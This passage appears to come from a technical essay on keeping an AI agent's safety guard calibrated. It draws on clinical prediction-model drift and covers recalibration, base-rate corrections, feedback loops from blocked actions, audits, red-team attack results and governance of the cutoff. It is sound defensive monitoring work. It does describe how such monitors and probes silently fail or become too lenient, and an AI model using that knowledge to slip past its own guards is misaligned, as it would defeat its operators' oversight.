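Even a large trial may record none of the rarest and worst harms in either group. If none occur in 400,000 actions, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 1 in 130,000 on their rate. A trial that ends without a catastrophe is therefore not a reason to relax a risk cap or remove an absolute prohibition.

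## Keeping the cutoff right as agents, users and guards change

Every test of a guard covers particular versions of the guard and the agent, with particular users, over a limited time. When any of these change, probabilities that were accurate in the test can become too high or too low. Hospitals have seen this calibration drift in their own prediction models for decades. It is easy to miss because a drifting model often still ranks patients by risk as well as before.

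### How medical predictions go out of date

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. Its estimates went from 1.4 times the actual death rate to 2.7 times, while its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

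Deaths fell as surgery and aftercare improved. Predicted risk rose because patients were older, and perhaps because surgeons had become more willing to operate on difficult cases. The same could happen with agents. If a better agent makes fewer mistakes, its users may give it riskier work, and the guard's scores would rise while actual harm fell. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that EuroSCORE's developers took 13 years to replace the original model.

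Some kinds of model drift more than others. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all seven models came to overestimate the risk. The error kept growing in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network, which are more flexible methods. Flexibility may not fully explain the difference. When Davis predicted deaths within 30 days of admission in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), one regression that limited the size of its weights drifted about as little as the random forest.

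Drift can also happen within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the Epic sepsis model's alerts around the time of each health system's first Covid-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after, it flagged 1,363 of 6,634, or 21%. Daily alerts had risen by 43% even though there were 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained.

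The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been right. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the patients who remained were sicker. Similarly, when a guard suddenly blocks more actions, no one can tell whether the extra blocks are right until someone labels a sample of them.

### Adjusting the scores or refitting the model

The right correction depends on what has changed. If harmful actions have become rarer but look the same as before, every score is too high in the same way, and the operator can correct them all by changing α, the intercept in the recalibration formula. If a team instead adopts a release process that uses force pushes every day, a force push becomes much weaker evidence of harm, while other warning signs remain as strong as before. Lowering every score would then make the guard too lenient about everything else, so the operator has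 to refit the model, re-estimating how much each sign matters.

Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, looked for both kinds of change in 25,344 admissions to intensive care units in southern Poland. They fitted a model to the first four-fifths of the admissions and tested it on the rest. It predicted that 44.4% of those patients would die, and 40.5% did. The calibration slope was close to 1, so the model's weights still worked, and lowering every patient's predicted odds of death by about 18% would remove most of the error. Yet 22 of the 48 patient characteristics, examined one at a time, had become more or less strongly associated with death, mostly because the mix of patients and hospitals in the data had changed. A change in how strongly one warning sign is associated with harm is therefore not enough reason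 to refit a guard.

Refitting can even make predictions worse. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, took a model of death within a year of a lung transplant, built on 2007–2009 data, and updated it in several ways over the following six years. Mortality fell from 17.8% in the original data to 13.2%. Lower Brier scores are better:

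| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score, updating every quarter | AUC, updating every quarter | Brier score, updating every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.118 |
| Adjust the intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.114 |
| Adjust the intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.114 |
| Refit the whole model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.114 |

A quarter's data contained only about 60 deaths, too few to estimate 15 numbers reliably. With two years of data for each update, refitting caught up with the simpler methods but did not beat them. This supports the earlier advice to fit only α and β when a guard's developers have only a few dozen harmful examples.

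The study makes frequent updating look easier than it is. It updated the model each quarter using the one-year survival of the previous quarter's patients, but a real hospital would have had to wait a year for those outcomes. Harm from an agent can also take months to surface, as when someone finally uses a leaked password.

Earlier comparisons mostly agree with these results. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) reports that in those comparisons recalibration did as well as refitting or better, especially when predictors kept the same relationship to the outcome, but that no method was always best. Recalibration also can't add a new predictor, such as whether a patient has had a vaccine that didn't exist when the model was built.

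The age of the data matters too. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a model fitted to data from five years of steady change is right for the middle of that period. If an agent's rate of harm fell steadily over the past year, the average for the year is already about six months out of date.

### What can change around a guard

A new agent model may make different kinds of mistakes, even if it makes fewer. New tools can also make existing actions more dangerous. For example, reading a file of passwords is riskier once the agent can send email. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) tested agents while their tools and sources of information changed. Cutoffs calibrated only on the user's prompt or the agent's final answer became too permissive, while those calibrated on the full sequence of steps held up better.

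Users change too. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, the share of Claude Code command-line users with a rule letting some shell commands skip the prompt was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. If an operator had measured the base rate in spring, users' habits would have been noticeably different by autumn.

The guard's inputs can also fail without anyone changing the guard. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems in use, found that calibration worsened before ranking did. The decline was more closely associated with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in the patients. If a guard relies on a check for uncommitted work in a repository and that check stops responding, the guard's probabilities may become inaccurate the same day.

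Finally, someone may replace the model that the guard relies on. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to flag harmful prompts. They set its cutoff to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probe or its cutoff.

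In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. After a different update, the probe's catch rate fell from 74% to 37%. The AUC fell by less than 0.01 both times, so a team that monitored only the AUC would have missed both failures.

How often this happens depends on the update. In the first part of the study, most comparisons replaced a raw model with one trained to follow instructions, and the false-flag rate at least doubled in eight of nine. In the second part, most updates were between models already trained to follow instructions, as in an ordinary upgrade, and the rate at least doubled or halved in three of nine. The two parts also used different input formats and data, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

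Shire and Kim fixed this by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the cutoff so that it again flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons from the first part, this brought the false-flag rate on other harmless prompts back to within 2% of its target. Resetting the cutoff doesn't guarantee the old catch rate, though. In the worst case above, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset.

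*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining such classifiers with every model update, because their performance collapsed after small changes in the numerical representations they take as input. Those changes were artificial, however, and ranking held up after the real updates that Shire and Kim tested. An operator can reasonably reset the cutoff first, then retrain if the catch rate is still too low.

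### When the probability changes and when the cutoff does

Suppose a guard's probabilities are accurate when 1% of proposed actions are harmful. A better agent then cuts the base rate to 0.1%, and nothing else changes. The base-rate correction then multiplies the odds behind every score by:

(0.001 / 0.999) / (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.099

A score of 5% is odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.0526. Multiplying by 0.099 gives odds of 0.0052, or a probability of about 0.5%. With a 1% cutoff, the guard was right to block this action before the change but should allow it now.

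If nobody corrects the scores, the guard will keep blocking every action it scores at 1% or more, including actions whose true risk is now only 0.1%. This treats a missed harm as 999 times as bad as a false block, when the operator chose 99. Failing to correct for a rise in the base rate is more dangerous. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, an action scored at 0.5% has a true risk of nearly 5%, and the guard will let it run.

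The correction subtracts the same amount, here about 2.3, from the log-odds of every score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, uses the same correction. It also cites a finding that 50 labelled examples can restore most of a model's lost calibration. A random sample of 50 actions won't work for a guard, because it will usually include no harmful ones.

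Instead of correcting the scores, an operator could raise the cutoff on the old scores to 9.2%, which would block the same actions. But anyone who read that cutoff would conclude that a missed harm was only about ten times as bad as a false block. If a colleague then recalibrated the scores without lowering the cutoff, the guard would start allowing actions with a true risk of 9%.

The cutoff should change only when C or L changes. If a false block costs $2, hourly backups might reduce the loss from a harmful action from $200 to $50, which would raise the cutoff from 1% to 3.8%. If the same folder starts to hold customer records and the loss becomes $20,000, the cutoff falls to 0.01%. Neither change alters the probability that a given command is harmful. Other decisions, such as running the agent overnight, can affect both the cutoff and that probability, because each false block wastes more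 time and the agent may attempt different work.

A change in the base rate can be hard to detect. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found that such a change left the inputs and the model's confidence unchanged, so every monitor based on those missed it. A statistical test on the mix of the model's decisions detected 95% to 99% of such changes.

That test is less sensitive when harm is rare. At auto mode's published error rates, a fall in the base rate of harm from 1% to 0.1% would lower the block rate from about 1.2% to 0.5%. An 80% chance of detecting that drop would require about 2,400 actions before the change and 2,400 after. A fall from 0.1% to 0.01% would lower the block rate from 0.48% to 0.41%, and the same chance of detection would require about 126,000 actions before and 126,000 after. The block rate can therefore reveal large changes in the base rate, but detecting small ones requires audits.

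### What a blocked action would have done

Updating a guard requires actions with known outcomes, but nobody learns the outcome of a blocked action. Doctors have the same problem, because they can't observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways retraining can then go wrong.

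In one example, a model predicts that a patient is about to develop dangerously low blood pressure, and doctors prevent it. The records contain a high predicted risk and no low blood pressure, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. In the other, a hospital withholds a life-support machine from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for one group of patients, so none of them get the machine and more of them die. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts that the group's chance of survival is zero.

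A guard's logs can mislead in both directions. Suppose agents propose 1,000 force pushes, of which 50 would do harm. The guard blocks 800, including 49 of the harmful ones, and allows 200, including the last one. The true risk is 5%, but the estimate depends on how the developers treat the blocks:

| Treatment of blocked actions | Estimated risk | Effect with a 1% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as harmless, since no harm followed | 0.1% | The guard allows all force pushes |
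| Leave them out | 0.5% | The guard allows all force pushes |
| Count them as harmful, since the guard blocked them | 80% | The guard blocks all force pushes |

Leaving out the blocked force pushes doesn't work here, because the ones the guard allowed were those that looked safest. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that data from untreated patients can still be used to detect a change in a model's calibration. The method compares patients with the same predicted risk. It works if the decision to treat depended only on that prediction, or if any other influence on the decision stayed constant over time. It doesn't work for overall measures such as the AUC, because most untreated patients are low-risk.

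With a single cutoff of 1%, every action scored at 0.5% runs, so an operator can check directly whether 0.5% of them prove harmful. No action scored at 5% runs, so the operator needs some other evidence about those. There are three practical sources, each with its own gap:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts review a random sample of blocks | Whether the user had authorised the action, and roughly how bad it would have been | The actual outcome; experts may also share the guard's mistaken assumptions |
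| Replay blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system | What the command would have changed | Effects on outside services and people, and whether the user wanted the change |
| Audit a random sample of allowed actions | Real harm among the actions the guard let through | Everything about the actions it blocked |

Replay and review complement each other. For the command that would have deleted old branches, a replay shows which branches it would have deleted, and the user can say whether they meant to delete them. The replay must run on a copy with no network connection and no live passwords, or it could do the harm that the guard prevented. Replay works well for deletions and database changes. For an upload or an email, it can show little more than the content and the destination, so an expert has to judge the rest.

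Letting a random sample of blocked actions run would give the most reliable evidence. If 17% of auto mode's blocks are correct, releasing 100 blocked actions would allow about 17 harmful ones. If each destroys $200 of work, the total cost would be about $3,400. That may be acceptable for actions the team can easily undo, but not for the rest.

Expert time limits all of these methods, and a language model can label many more actions than people can. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines labels from both. The model labels every action, people label a small sample, and the differences between their labels on that sample are used to correct the model's total. If the model marks 0.5% of actions as harmful but overstates the rate by 0.2 percentage points on the sample, the corrected estimate is 0.3%. In a test on question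 answering, this method detected a decline sooner than monitoring without the model's labels. With a guard, the human sample may contain very few harmful actions, which would make the correction unreliable.

### Measuring both errors again after a repair

A fix that reduces one kind of error can increase the other, or introduce new errors of the same kind. Anthropic cut auto mode's misses on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%, mainly by giving the guard more information about the systems it protects. Apollo had withheld some attacks so that Anthropic could not tune the guard to them. On those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught.

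The 2% matters because it applies to a much larger group. Suppose the old version missed 120 of 1,000 of these attacks. The new version would catch 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 of the 880 that the old version stopped, leaving about 78 misses, nearly a quarter of them new. A team that compares only the two miss rates won't see these new misses, so it should run both versions on the same cases and examine every verdict that changed.

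Anthropic did not publish a new false-block rate with this result, so the net benefit is unknown. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and the cutoff is 1%, cutting the miss rate from 12% to 7% is worthwhile as long as the false-block rate rises by less than about 0.5 percentage points. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the limit is about 0.05 points. Both limits hold only if real harmful actions are as hard to catch as the synthetic ones, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate for real traffic.

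*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a system that checks both error rates before accepting any update. The system adds a small correction layer to a classifier that screens conversations for harmful content. When a monitor detects a change in the traffic, people label a fresh sample and the system adjusts the layer. It accepts the adjustment only if the catch rate hasn't fallen, and the false-block rate hasn't risen, by more than a set tolerance. If no adjustment passes, people label more examples, and retraining the classifier is the last resort. An adjustment passed within the labelling budget in 79 of 100 simulated episodes in which a new category of content appeared.

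Their monitor would be too slow for most agents. In a separate test, it detected all ten new categories, but typically only after the new category reached 11.5% of traffic. An agent whose harmful actions rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 could do a lot of damage while staying far below that level.

### A maintenance routine

Yearly reviews are too slow when the agent can change overnight. Davis, Lasko and colleagues recommend updating in response to rapid drift and not only on a fixed schedule. A guard needs regular checks as well as checks tied to particular events. This timetable is a starting point for a team whose agents take about 10,000 actions a day:

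| When | What to check | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Blocks for each class of action, missing inputs, and users who turn the guard off | A count that chance can't explain, or any input that stops arriving |
| Monthly | Random samples of allowed and blocked actions, with extra cases near the cutoff | The observed rate of harm is clearly above or below the scores |
| Before any change to the agent model, its tools, or the guard's model or instructions | Stored harmful and harmless cases, run through the old and new versions | Either error rises by more than the agreed tolerance |
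| Quarterly, and after any major change in the work | C, L, the definition of harm, and whether the stored cases still resemble current work | The costs imply a different cutoff, or the cases are out of date |

The daily limits should allow for chance. A guard that blocks 48 actions a day on average will block between about 27 and 69 on nearly every day if the blocks are independent, and the range is wider if they cluster in a few sessions. A control chart that adds up each day's deviation from the expected count can detect smaller changes, because a slight but persistent rise eventually crosses a limit. Feng and colleagues used one to monitor the calibration of a model that predicts nausea after surgery, and it raised an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic.

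The stored cases are useful only if they stay the same between comparisons. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who use language models to label data, recommends running a fixed set whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and pausing or returning to the previous setup if the results get worse. It warns that even changing the numerical precision or hardware can alter a model's answers. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control those, so they should also run the set on a schedule. When the cases need replacing, the team should run the old and new sets once on the same guard, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the test for a change in the guard.

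When a check fails, the operator should start with the simplest explanation, which is that inputs are missing and need repair. If the inputs are intact and the scores are too high or too low overall, the intercept needs adjusting. If high and low scores are wrong in different directions, the slope needs adjusting too. Refitting makes sense when the meaning of particular kinds of action has changed and there are enough new harmful examples to learn from. Jenkins and colleagues also discuss models that update themselves continuously, but these can give the same case different answers from one day to the next. For a guard, that would make blocks harder to explain, and the guard would keep updating its scores from data that lacks the outcomes of blocked actions.

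Different people should control the guard's probabilities and the values of C and L. The engineers who maintain the guard can recalibrate its scores once the new version passes the stored cases. The owners of the systems at risk should set C and L, together with someone who represents customers whose data the agent can reach, and the cutoff then follows from the formula. If engineers could also move the cutoff, they might raise it to quiet complaints about false blocks when the scores were at fault.

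In an emergency, anyone on call should be able to lower the cutoff or pause the agents at once. Raising the cutoff or turning the guard off should require a second person's approval, because those changes remove protection. The agent must not be able to edit the setting. In Claude Code, administrators can fix the default mode for a whole organisation or disable auto mode entirely. Each change needs a record of the old and new values, the agent and guard versions, and the reason. It also needs a review date, because a cutoff raised during an outage can easily stay raised for months.
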